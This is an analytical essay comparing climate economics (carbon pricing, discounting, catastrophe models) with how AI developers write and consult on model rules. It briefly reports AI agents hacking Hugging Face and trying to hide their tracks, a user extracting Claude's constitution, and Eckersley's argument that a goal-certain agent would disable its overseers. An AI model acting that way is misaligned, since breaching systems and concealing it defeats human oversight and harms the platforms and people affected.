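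They also suggest that voters in the 2024 election implicitly chose a high discount rate, and that an election is arguably no worse a way to choose the rate than experts or markets. But nobody asked those voters about the discount rate, and they were choosing a president on dozens of other issues. A figure that changes with each president is also a poor basis for deciding whether to build a power plant that will run for forty years.

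Congress never voted on any of these changes, though agencies invited comments on many of the rules that used the SCC, and the EPA put its 2023 method through peer review. But each administration could present its choice as a matter of method by citing the 2003 circular, bond yields or scientific uncertainty. None had to tell the public how much a death in Mozambique or a flood in 2126 should matter. An explicit ethical principle might not have saved the SCC in 2025, but the administration would have had to say that it rejected the principle. The written rules that AI developers give their models can also come under political pressure, as the next section discusses.

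### Britain's carbon values

Britain used an SCC with equity weights in 2002, but since 2009 its government has based the carbon values in policy appraisals on the cost of meeting climate targets. Analysts rank possible emission cuts from cheapest to most expensive and add them up until they meet the target. The value is the cost of the last tonne cut. Guidance from 2021 set the value of a tonne emitted in 2020 at £241, with a range of 50% either way.

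This value depends on the cost of meeting the target, whereas the American one estimates the harm from a tonne of CO2. If heat pumps become cheaper, the British value can fall even though the harm is unchanged. A minister can use it to choose the cheapest way to reach the target, but not to judge whether the target is worth its cost. The 2021 American group added that anyone who sets a target implicitly puts a value on the harm from emissions beyond it.

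Britain's value judgement is therefore in the target, where more people can see it. Parliament wrote the goal of net zero emissions by 2050 into law in 2019, so a government that wants to abandon it has to change the law. The Conservative Party promised in 2025 to repeal the act behind the targets, and voters can judge that promise without knowing what a discount rate is. Some choices remain hidden, because officials can still change the carbon values by revising their forecasts of what technology will cost.

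### Fewer studies show several rates

American officials were fairly open about discounting. The 2010 group published results at three rates and asked agencies to consider the whole range. In 2023, the EPA calculated nine sets of estimates, one for each combination of damage model and discount rate, and averaged them into three. But most people saw only one of the three. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reported the withdrawal and described the old policy as a metric of $190 per ton.

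Researchers have also become less likely to show several rates, as noted in the section on equity weights. The share of studies that do so has fallen from about 60% to roughly half. The exact size of the decline is unclear because Zito Guerriero and colleagues put the share of recent studies with a single rate at "nearly half" in their introduction and at "more than half" later on.

The omission can matter a great deal. In one set of results they cite, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% raised the SCC from $80 to $308. Differences in the discount rate explain about a quarter of the variation between published estimates, so reporting a second rate would not show the effect of every important assumption. But it would usually take little extra work, because many models apply the discount rate last, after calculating the damage for every year.

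## Writing rules for AI models with public input

American officials could change the social cost of carbon (SCC) by choosing a different discount rate or deciding whose harm counted. AI companies make similar judgements, which affect hundreds of millions of people, when they write model rules, the documents that describe how an AI model should behave. They have to decide, for example, whether a chatbot will write campaign messages aimed at one kind of voter, or explain how to unlock a phone without its code.

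### Who writes the rules

OpenAI published the first version of its rules, the Model Spec, in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change, and that staff from research, product, safety, legal and other teams approve the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of the Model Spec. Most changes come from public complaints, problems found in testing, new safety policies or new products.

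OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. No user or developer can override the hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb. Most of the rest are defaults, such as the model's tone, which people can change. The company tries to write rules up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, so a model may break a rule because its training doesn't yet reflect it.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026. The first added principles for agents that act on a user's behalf, and the third added a section on users aged 13 to 17. The latest clarified how a model should respond to a question with a false premise.

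Anthropic calls the rules for its Claude models a constitution. The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists several Claude models among its contributors and acknowledges external reviewers. Anthropic uses the text in training to produce example data and to rank the model's answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). The constitution relies more on explained principles than on rigid rules.

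Microsoft published a draft of its own rules on 14 September 2026, after five to six months of work and consultations with experts. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company isn't training models on the draft yet. Microsoft plans to publish a revised version late in 2026 and use it from 2027. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts.

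All three companies ask outsiders for advice, but their own employees write the rules and approve them.

### A constitution from a public vote

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

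Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.27. A statement that 60% of each group agrees with scores 0.36 and ranks higher. But if the first group makes up 70% of participants, the lower-scoring statement has more support overall, 72% against 60%. The rule resembles Nash welfare, except that it ignores group sizes.

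The researchers used the statements with the highest scores to write a constitution. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The public version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. It left out statements that split the groups, including one about prioritising marginalised communities and one about putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

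Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared their answers found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. These results are mildly encouraging, and at least show that public input needn't make a model worse.

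The researchers still had a lot of influence. They removed statements they considered irrelevant, merged similar ones and reworded the rest as training instructions. Anthropic also kept its own constitution for its products, though it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, when it released Claude 3 in 2024.

The scoring rule has a more basic limitation. When it drops a statement about liberty and collective welfare, users still ask questions on which the two conflict. The model then answers them based on its other rules and its training, in a way nobody has voted on.

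### What OpenAI asked and what it changed

OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), and then a fuller exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). For the fuller exercise, OpenAI recruited roughly 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant was given between five and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. Participants didn't read the Model Spec.

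The researchers also had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it measures agreement on pairs of answers, a random ranking would score 50%. An average of 80% could mean that each person disagrees with a fifth of the rankings or that a minority disagrees with most of them. The ranking model had also learned from human preferences, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Spec.

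OpenAI used two methods to choose changes, without putting them to a vote. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, noticing, for instance, that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Selecting changes by how much they raise overall agreement favours views that many participants share, and OpenAI left the disagreements between participants for later research.

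OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It credits the exercise with several September 2025 improvements to the sections on safety limits and truthfulness. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed the guidelines on political content but did not adopt two public preferences, on tailored political messages and erotica. Participants never saw the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have approved them.

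OpenAI had a reasonable case for holding back on political messages. A participant may find one persuasive letter to one voter harmless, while the company also has to consider someone generating a million of them. But OpenAI says that a change is less likely to be adopted the higher it would go in the hierarchy of rules, so the public has the least influence on the rules that users can't override.

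Microsoft's consultation is the newest and least structured exercise. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that it invited comments for six weeks and asked open questions, such as how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state. Anyone could respond, so the comments will probably overrepresent people with strong views and organisations with staff to write them. The draft has no voting rule, and Microsoft decides what to revise.

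### Stating the premises behind each rule

The best sentences in the IPCC's summaries state which conclusions follow from which assumptions. Rules for AI models could do the same, although this is an inference from how the two work. For example, a company could list two premises under a rule against tailored political messages. The factual premise would be that such messages can change many votes when a machine writes millions of them. The value premise would be that preventing this matters more than giving campaigners a cheaper tool. Critics could then say which premise they reject, and the participants in OpenAI's study might have turned out to disagree only about the factual one.

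Companies already publish some of their premises. OpenAI lists its three goals as empowering users and developers, preventing serious harm, and maintaining its own "license to operate". The third is the company's interest in staying in business, and users benefit from knowing that it influences the rules.

Microsoft and Anthropic have published conflicting premises about the moral status of AI. Reuters reports that Microsoft calls its AI "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, whereas Anthropic is "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status. Microsoft's position combines a claim that its models are not conscious with a judgement about what they deserve. Someone could accept the claim and still want to know what would change the company's mind about the judgement.

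A company might have good or bad motives for keeping the reasons for its rules secret. Explaining exactly why one question about a virus is acceptable and another is not may help an attacker find a way around the rule. That justifies withholding some details about weapons, but not the reasons for a rule about politics or flattery. Secrecy also may not last. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of the document that shaped its values, weeks before Anthropic published the official version.

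Publishing a text also doesn't explain it. The constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that language models process. The legal scholar Yuval Shany argues, in an article presented in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that if Anthropic thinks the public will find the document inaccessible, it should have produced a version better suited to the public. A short statement of premises under each contested rule would help more than extra pages of philosophy.

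Readers also can't rule out that a lawyer or marketing department added the stated reasons afterwards as rationalisations. But a company that has published a reason has to defend it when a later rule contradicts it, so borrowing this practice seems worth the fairly small effort.

### Showing what rival premises would change

American agencies published the social cost of carbon (SCC) at several discount rates, which let readers see how much the estimate depended on one ethical choice. A developer could similarly publish how its model would behave under different ethical choices. Askell and colleagues suggest a useful starting point, which is to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the way of responding that would be best overall.

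Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same request. An answer gives each honest user one unit of benefit, but a few users misuse it to harm others. The table uses invented numbers to show what the model should do if harm to others counts as much as benefit to users, three times as much, or ten times as much.

| Request | Misusers per 1,000 | Harm per misuser | Equal weight | Triple weight | Tenfold weight |
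|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to sharpen a knife | 1 | 10 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| How to pick a lock | 20 | 10 | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| How to unlock a phone without its code | 5 | 100 | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |

For the phone, the benefit is 995 units and the harm is 500, so the model should answer if the two have equal weight. If harm has triple weight, it counts as 1,500 and the model should refuse. The number of misusers is a factual question that better data could settle, while the weight on harm is a value judgement. Two people who disagree about the phone can use the table to see which of these they disagree about, and they may find that they agree about knives and locks.

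Training a separate model for each set of values would be expensive, but OpenAI's study suggests a cheaper method. In that study, a model ranked thousands of answers using a written Spec, and the researchers reran it to test new wording. They could rerun it on rival versions of a contested rule and publish how often the preferred answer changes. The results would be rough because they depend on which AI model does the ranking, and because a trained model may not behave as its rules require. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents scenarios for measuring how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, which could help check whether a trained model follows its rules.

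A more serious objection is that the developer would choose the rows and columns. It could make its own rule look moderate by including an absurdly strict option and an absurdly lax one. Model rules also contain hundreds of judgements, compared with a handful in the SCC, so no table could cover them all. It would make sense to start with the subjects where OpenAI found the most disagreement. Even then, most people would probably hear only about the default, just as most heard only about $190 a tonne.

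### Experts who map and a public that chooses

Edenhofer and Kowarsch wanted experts to map the policy options, and governments to choose among them. AI now has two international bodies that could do some of the mapping.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contributed to each of the editions published in January 2025 and February 2026. Like the IPCC, it summarises existing research, takes advice from government nominees, and makes no policy recommendations. But its writers control the content, and governments don't approve the text line by line. The writers therefore avoid approval sessions like the one in Berlin and can publish far more often. However, governments can more easily ignore findings they never agreed to.

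The UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. The members serve as individuals, and their annual report is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, a rule very close to the IPCC's.

Neither body is responsible for comparing moral views about how models should behave. The safety report focuses on what AI systems can do, what risks they create and how to manage those risks. The UN panel's mandate covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Both deal with values indirectly when they choose which risks to cover, but neither has anything like the IPCC's 2014 chapter on ethics. The UN panel could commission a chapter on what several moral views would each imply for a disputed rule, without changing its mandate.

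Finding a legitimate body to make the choice is harder. A company's users live in almost every country, and no parliament represents them all. For a few important rules, the best available candidate is probably a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery and hear from experts before they decide. They would have time to consider the trade-offs that participants in OpenAI's study judged in isolation.

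France held a citizens' convention on climate policy in 2019 and 2020. Its 150 randomly chosen members drew up 149 proposals, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". Macron rejected three of them within days, and the government later weakened many more. An assembly on AI rules could end the same way unless the AI company commits in advance to adopt the assembly's decisions, or at least to publish a reason for each one it rejects.

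Using assemblies raises strong objections. One is speed, since OpenAI revised its rules four times in under a year, while an IPCC assessment takes more than five years. A company that pays for the assembly, picks the experts and writes the options can also shape the outcome without overruling anyone. If the members have to reach consensus, they may produce a text so vague that the company can interpret it however it likes. Majority votes with published dissents would reduce this problem. The other two objections are reasons to use assemblies only for a few rules that change slowly, and to leave the model's tone to the company.

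### When a government chooses

Elected governments have a better claim to represent the public than a company does, so one option is to let them decide how AI models should behave. Some governments already try to do this. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require services to uphold "core socialist values".

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI. In December the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

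Many people would agree that a chatbot shouldn't secretly push a party's views, and participants in both public exercises valued objectivity. Deciding what counts as neutral is harder. A model that mentions racial discrimination when a user asks about income gaps might seem truthful to one official and ideological to another. The order partly settles that question by naming only one ideology.

It formally covers only what the government buys, but a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version. The company may also drop a rule before anyone complains. Such changes could be as hard to notice as a new discount rate.

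Governments can also press a company to remove limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic give up its contractual bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Those bans were in a contract and not in Claude's constitution, but companies that saw this happen know they may lose government business over the values they put in writing.

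Publishing a model's rules offers some protection. OpenAI argues that it constrains change because the company has to make any change explicit. But published rules also give a hostile official specific sentences to attack. Under the July order, companies can show that they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing their specifications and tests, so in this case publication may help a company defend itself. Writing the rules with public input would help more, because a government would have to overrule a thousand citizens as well as the company.

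### Fixing limits before optimising

Governments set a temperature limit, and modellers then looked for the cheapest way to stay within it. AI companies have adopted this approach more fully than any of the others, whether or not they had climate policy in mind. OpenAI has hard rules, Anthropic bans its models from helping with biological weapons whatever the benefit, and Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* overrides anything an operator or user wants. According to Hennis, a Microsoft model must fail at its task if success would "meaningfully violate" the code, and must never resist correction or shutdown.

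The case for such limits became much stronger in July 2026, when roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters this was "a warning shot". Without such limits, an agent that weighs every rule against success can justify breaking a rule if the task seems important enough.

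Limits have weaknesses too. Scientists can measure whether warming has passed 2°C, but a model has to judge whether it has broken a limit that uses a word like "meaningfully". Microsoft describes its code as something to aim for and does not guarantee that its models comply. Limits also decide very little about ordinary requests. The weights hidden in preference training still shape every answer that breaks no hard rule, just as the discount rate still shaped the cheapest route to 2°C.

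Public input may be more useful for setting hard rules than the companies assume. The 2023 scoring rule settled trade-offs badly because it discarded whatever divided people, but a limit that no user can override ought to have broad support. A company could put its proposed hard rules to a vote in many countries and look closely at any that one group rejects. It would still need experts to check the rules that pass, because a popular ban can still stop a doctor from getting an answer.

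## Where the assumptions of climate economics do not hold for AI

If a popular ban stops an AI from answering a doctor's question, the doctor loses something. A climate economist would start by putting a dollar value on that loss, but nobody can look up what the answer was worth. Economists can calculate a carbon price because they assume that all harms can be measured in the same unit, that one tonne of emissions hardly changes the future, that people read the result before anyone acts on it, that the calculation doesn't change people's preferences, and that everyone lives with the same outcome. All five assumptions are questionable for AI, and several are questionable for climate policy too.

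### Answers without a common unit

An integrated assessment model (IAM) converts floods and failed harvests into lost consumption so that a formula can add them up. A reward model's scores have no comparable unit. If a user asks a chatbot whether the novel they spent six years writing is any good, a reward model can score a more honest answer and a kinder one, but those scores can't be converted into dollars or days of good health.

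*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a single number can misrepresent even one person's values, because that person may have no exchange rate between honesty and kindness. It suggests describing such values with ranges or several numbers, and learning a single reward only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value for another.

The dollar is a partly artificial unit even in climate economics, because economists have to construct prices for deaths and species. But the cost of cutting emissions does come in dollars, unlike the harm from a less honest answer.

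Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, makes the stronger claim that for some choices no formula is satisfactory in any unit. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. One starts with a group of people who all have excellent lives, at welfare level 100. Raising them to 101 and adding a huge number of people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, doesn't seem to make the world worse. Giving everyone level 2 instead seems at least as good, if the added group is large enough. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is clearly better. Yet many people believe that the original population was at least as good as any population at level 3, however large. These four judgements can't all be true, so a formula that ranks every outcome must violate at least one of them.

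Letting an AI system learn its objective from people doesn't help, because people's choices contain the same circle. Eckersley therefore thinks that AI systems in high-stakes settings, such as hospitals, should not rank every pair of outcomes. They could leave some comparisons open, though he proves that at least two must stay open, because the others would settle a single open one. Alternatively, the system could assign a probability to one outcome being better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four judgements, so at least one judgement must have at least a 25% chance of being broken. For a circle of n judgements, that minimum is 1/n. The system could then act when one option is sufficiently likely to be best and otherwise ask a person.

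Eckersley notes that the same theorems apply to the value of a statistical life and the British health service's measure of healthy years. His criticism therefore applies to climate economics, especially since climate policy affects who will be born. Whether it applies to the novelist's question is less clear, because nobody has proved that honesty and kindness lead to such a circle. A government that leaves a comparison open must also still choose, as with the atoll.

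### Changes too large for a price per tonne

The SCC measures the harm from emitting one more tonne of CO2, assuming the rest of the future stays the same. That assumption is reasonable for a decision about one power plant, and a similar one might be reasonable for a decision about one chatbot answer, but it fails for a decision to build AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. After a century, people would be almost 14,000 times as rich as today instead of seven times. With a δ of 1% and an η of 1.5, the discount rate would rise from 4% to 16%, so the rate used to evaluate the decision would depend on which option was chosen.

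Economists can reasonably reply that we should compare whole futures using the welfare function W, instead of using prices for small changes. DICE already does this when it ranks climate policies. But some of these futures contain a catastrophe, and the ranking then depends on how W treats people who have almost nothing.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people should give up today for one guaranteed unit of consumption about two centuries from now. If people consume 1 today and c in the future, that unit brings c^(−η) times as much wellbeing as a unit today. Writing y for ln c, its expected value is

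β × ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where f(y) is the probability density of y and β is the discount factor for pure time preference. If y follows a normal curve with a known mean μ and a known spread s, the integral is finite, and the value is β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2).

But people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, and allowing for errors in that estimate turns the normal curve into a Student t distribution. The two look almost the same in the middle. In the far tail, where the disasters are, the normal curve falls faster than e^(−ηy) rises, while the t distribution falls only as a power of y.

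Suppose η is 2 and the density falls with the 11th power. Each tenfold drop in consumption makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable. The density shrinks by a factor of less than three between the tenth drop and the eleventh, so the eleventh adds about 35 times as much to the sum as the tenth. Later drops add even more, so the sum is infinite. Further observations raise the power, which means the contributions start growing only at larger drops, but no finite number of observations makes the sum finite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

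The theorem holds only if the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Losses must also have no upper limit, and people's prior knowledge must not rule out an enormous spread of outcomes. The discount rate doesn't affect the result as long as future wellbeing counts for something.

Nobody could live on a ten-billionth of today's consumption, and Weitzman didn't suppose otherwise. He set a minimum, D, below which civilisation ends:

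D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

Here λ is the value of avoiding that end, as a multiple of a person's consumption. If η = 2 and λ = 100, which is close to ordinary estimates of the value of a statistical life, D is about 1% of today's consumption. The minimum makes the sum finite, but the sum grows without limit as λ rises, and nobody knows how large λ should be for a whole civilisation. Weitzman calculated that if λ is 1,000, people should give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. By the same calculation, they should give up 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if it is 10,000.

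### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that a formula with no limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption leads to absurd decisions. Under such a formula, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^20, whereas societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous.

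He also showed that the sum becomes infinite only if the tail is very fat compared with η. To measure the tail, he collected the falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half made up about 1% of the observations. He concluded that the sum would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally assume. He also took ice-core records covering 400,000 years as evidence that doubling CO2 could not cause more than about 12°C of warming, whereas Weitzman had assumed a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

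Nordhaus makes a strong case against the infinite value but a weaker one against Weitzman's worry. An upper limit on warming doesn't set a limit on damage, because nobody knows what 12°C would do. A country whose economy collapses can trade with its neighbours or receive aid from them, but the whole planet can't. Nordhaus also concluded that unlikely disasters can matter a great deal even when the sum is finite. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular form.

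Weitzman and Nordhaus both mentioned AI in passing. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen comparable risks, and Nordhaus named "robotic enslavement". Neither applied the theorem to AI. Anyone who did would have even less evidence for limiting the losses than climate economists have, because ice cores record past changes in climate and there is no similar record of machines cleverer than their makers. But the theorem is little help in choosing between policies if all of them carry a risk of catastrophe. Stopping AI research, for example, might leave people exposed to a pandemic that AI could have prevented. Weitzman saw the same problem with nuclear power and geoengineering as responses to climate change. Zito Guerriero and colleagues warn that a rule of always avoiding the worst outcome can lead to paralysis, because it provides no way to rank the many possible disasters.

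### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, avoids infinite losses by giving death a wellbeing of zero and adding a constant, ū, to the usual formula so that life is worth more than death:

U(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η)

In his first model, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by g = 10% and brings a probability p that everyone dies. Society should continue as long as

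p × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

If p is 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on η:

| η | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
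|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If p is 2%, society should not start, whatever η is, because v is already above 5. Jones made up both values of p, so the model can show what the answer depends on but not how much risk is safe.

Pure time preference cancels out of this model, so the acceptable risk of extinction depends mainly on η. Stern's value of 1 would justify a one-in-three chance of extinction, while the value of 2 that Nordhaus used in 2007 would justify only 4%. A lower η therefore supports taking more risk with AI, although Stern's lower η supported faster action against danger in the climate dispute.

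This is because wellbeing has a ceiling when η is above 1. At η = 2, today's average American life scores 6, and no amount of wealth can raise the score above 7. At η = 1 or below there is no ceiling, so unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. But when η is above 1, wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, unless someone adds a minimum, as Weitzman did. Economists can usually ignore both problems because ordinary climate forecasts stay far from unlimited wealth and from zero consumption.

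In a second model, society faces the risk of extinction only once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| η | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

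The prospect of longer lives justifies taking much more risk with AI than the prospect of greater wealth does, because the limit on how much people can gain from consumption doesn't apply to extra years of life. Climate policy has no close counterpart to this. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, points out that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer.

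Caring more about the future can also increase the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate with unlimited consumption and η = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect health. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer.

Many people will doubt the formula because of the 91%. The formula treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference. The model also omits the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which could be better than accepting the risk now or giving up the benefits.

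### Recommendations and actions

An IAM can exploit a flaw in its objective just as an AI system can, but people read its recommendations before acting on them. When RICE sent capital out of the richest region, for example, it did so only in a simulation. The AI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without that human review.

Training also searches far more options than an economist compares, so it is more likely to pick one because of an error in its score. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 equally good answers, with random errors that have a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest score will be about 3.2 points too high. If an economist compares three equally good policies with errors of the same size, the highest score will be only about 0.8 points too high on average.

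A defender of optimising can point out that developers test models before release and can make agents ask permission for important actions. Both measures restore part of the protection an economist has, though asking permission makes the agent slower. Climate policy can lose the same protection if officials must follow a formula mechanically, and Eckersley's warning explicitly covers rigid bureaucracies. In practice, though, American courts and presidents have overruled the SCC several times.

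Eckersley conjectures, but has not proved, that certainty itself makes powerful AI dangerous. An agent that is sure of its goal has a reason to disable anyone who might get in the way, while an agent that doubts its goal has more reason to leave people in control. This argument seems incomplete, because an agent could be unsure about ethics and still be sure that more power would help under every ethical view it considers.

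In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want to replace optimising with satisficing. By this they mean meeting several minimum standards at once, without trading one for another or pursuing any single goal to an extreme. They contrast it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips.

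Their preferred guide is the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a ring-shaped diagram whose inner edge marks what people need, such as health and education, and whose outer edge marks limits on environmental damage. They argue that an AI tasked with keeping everyone between those edges would be less likely to cause a disaster than one tasked with maximising economic output. Much of their criticism is of economies that pursue endless growth, so it applies to conventional climate economics at least as much as to AI.

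Satisficing would remove the reward for going to extremes, but an agent may still go to extremes to make sure that it has done enough. Eckersley cites Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips and always assigns some chance to having miscounted. Rounding its estimated chance of success, or slightly penalizing every extra action, would probably fix that case. A harder problem arises when an agent can't meet all the standards. A hospital system with ten patients and eight beds still has to choose who goes without, and the standards don't determine that choice. Similarly, temperature limits don't settle when emissions fall, which still depends on the discount rate. O'Neill and colleagues present an argument and a list of policies, but do not test an AI system trained this way.

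### Preferences that AI can change

Suppose 40% of people who use a news assistant like angry headlines. After a year of reading them, 70% do. A developer who measures satisfaction will report a great success, although many of these users are now worse served, judged by the standards they started with. The developer can't settle which standard to use by collecting more preferences, because the assistant has changed what people prefer.

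Jaakkola and Millner's planners allow for a later change of view, but the probability of that change is an input to the model. An AI system that talks to people every day could alter that probability, and could raise its score by moving people towards views that are easier to satisfy.

This objection also applies to economics to some extent. O'Neill and colleagues point out that advertising shapes what people want, so market prices partly reflect advertising. This weakens the case for basing the discount rate on people's saving. But a chatbot can influence the same people whose choices later train it, whereas savers don't interact with DICE.

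*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that preferences are the wrong thing to combine, because people construct them from reasons and values, often for a particular situation, and because they change over time. It proposes aligning each AI system instead with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. For example, a tutor should help a student learn even if the student would rather have the finished essay. But people will bring their preferences to that negotiation, so the proposal changes what they have to agree on more than it reduces their disagreement.

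*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) offers a more concrete method. It defines values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else. If you are picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, wanting a place that allows an intimate conversation reflects a value, while needing it to be open is only a practical requirement.

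In their method, a chatbot interviews people about how an AI should respond to a specific request and writes down the values behind their answers. Participants then see pairs of values and say which is wiser for that situation. The results form a network called a moral graph, in which the values that people judge wisest rank highest.

They tried it with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants wanted the AI to help her make her own choice, and others wanted it to help her find people with more life experience. A chatbot could do both, even though the participants might vote for opposite abortion laws. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not rank first. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked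 near the top, although nobody had labelled those women as experts.

This is encouraging evidence that people will accept the procedure, but the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph. Participants also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. The chatbot may have helped them discover their values or may have influenced them, and we can't tell which from how satisfied they were.

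A similar interview could improve surveys about climate policy, in which several philosophers objected to expressing their views as values of δ and η. But it would not settle who should pay for emission cuts. Much of the argument over climate costs is a conflict in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and Klingefjord and colleagues say their approach is poorly suited to such conflicts.

### One atmosphere and many AI models

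Two religious communities have to share a climate, but they can use chatbots that give different advice about prayer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* therefore rejects the goal of aligning one powerful system with humanity's combined preferences, and favours many systems, each with its own agreed standards. Where this works, it is better than any of the averages or votes in climate economics, because nobody has to compromise.

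Using a variety of models, like giving individual users separate answers, fails when the effects reach other people. Klingefjord and colleagues describe political parties that each use AI to win votes. Each model may do exactly what its party wants, but together they may produce campaigns so persuasive that voters can no longer trust what they read. Emissions pose the same problem, because each polluter gains while everyone shares the harm. There may also be less variety than it seems if a few companies build most of the models and decide which standards their customers can change.

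Extinction would be shared even more completely than the climate. In Jones's first model, with a yearly risk of 2% and η = 2, the average American should refuse to run the AI at all. Someone who consumes half as much has a v of only 2.5 and should want to run it, because extra income would improve their life more. The two can have different chatbots, but they have to decide together whether to take the risk.
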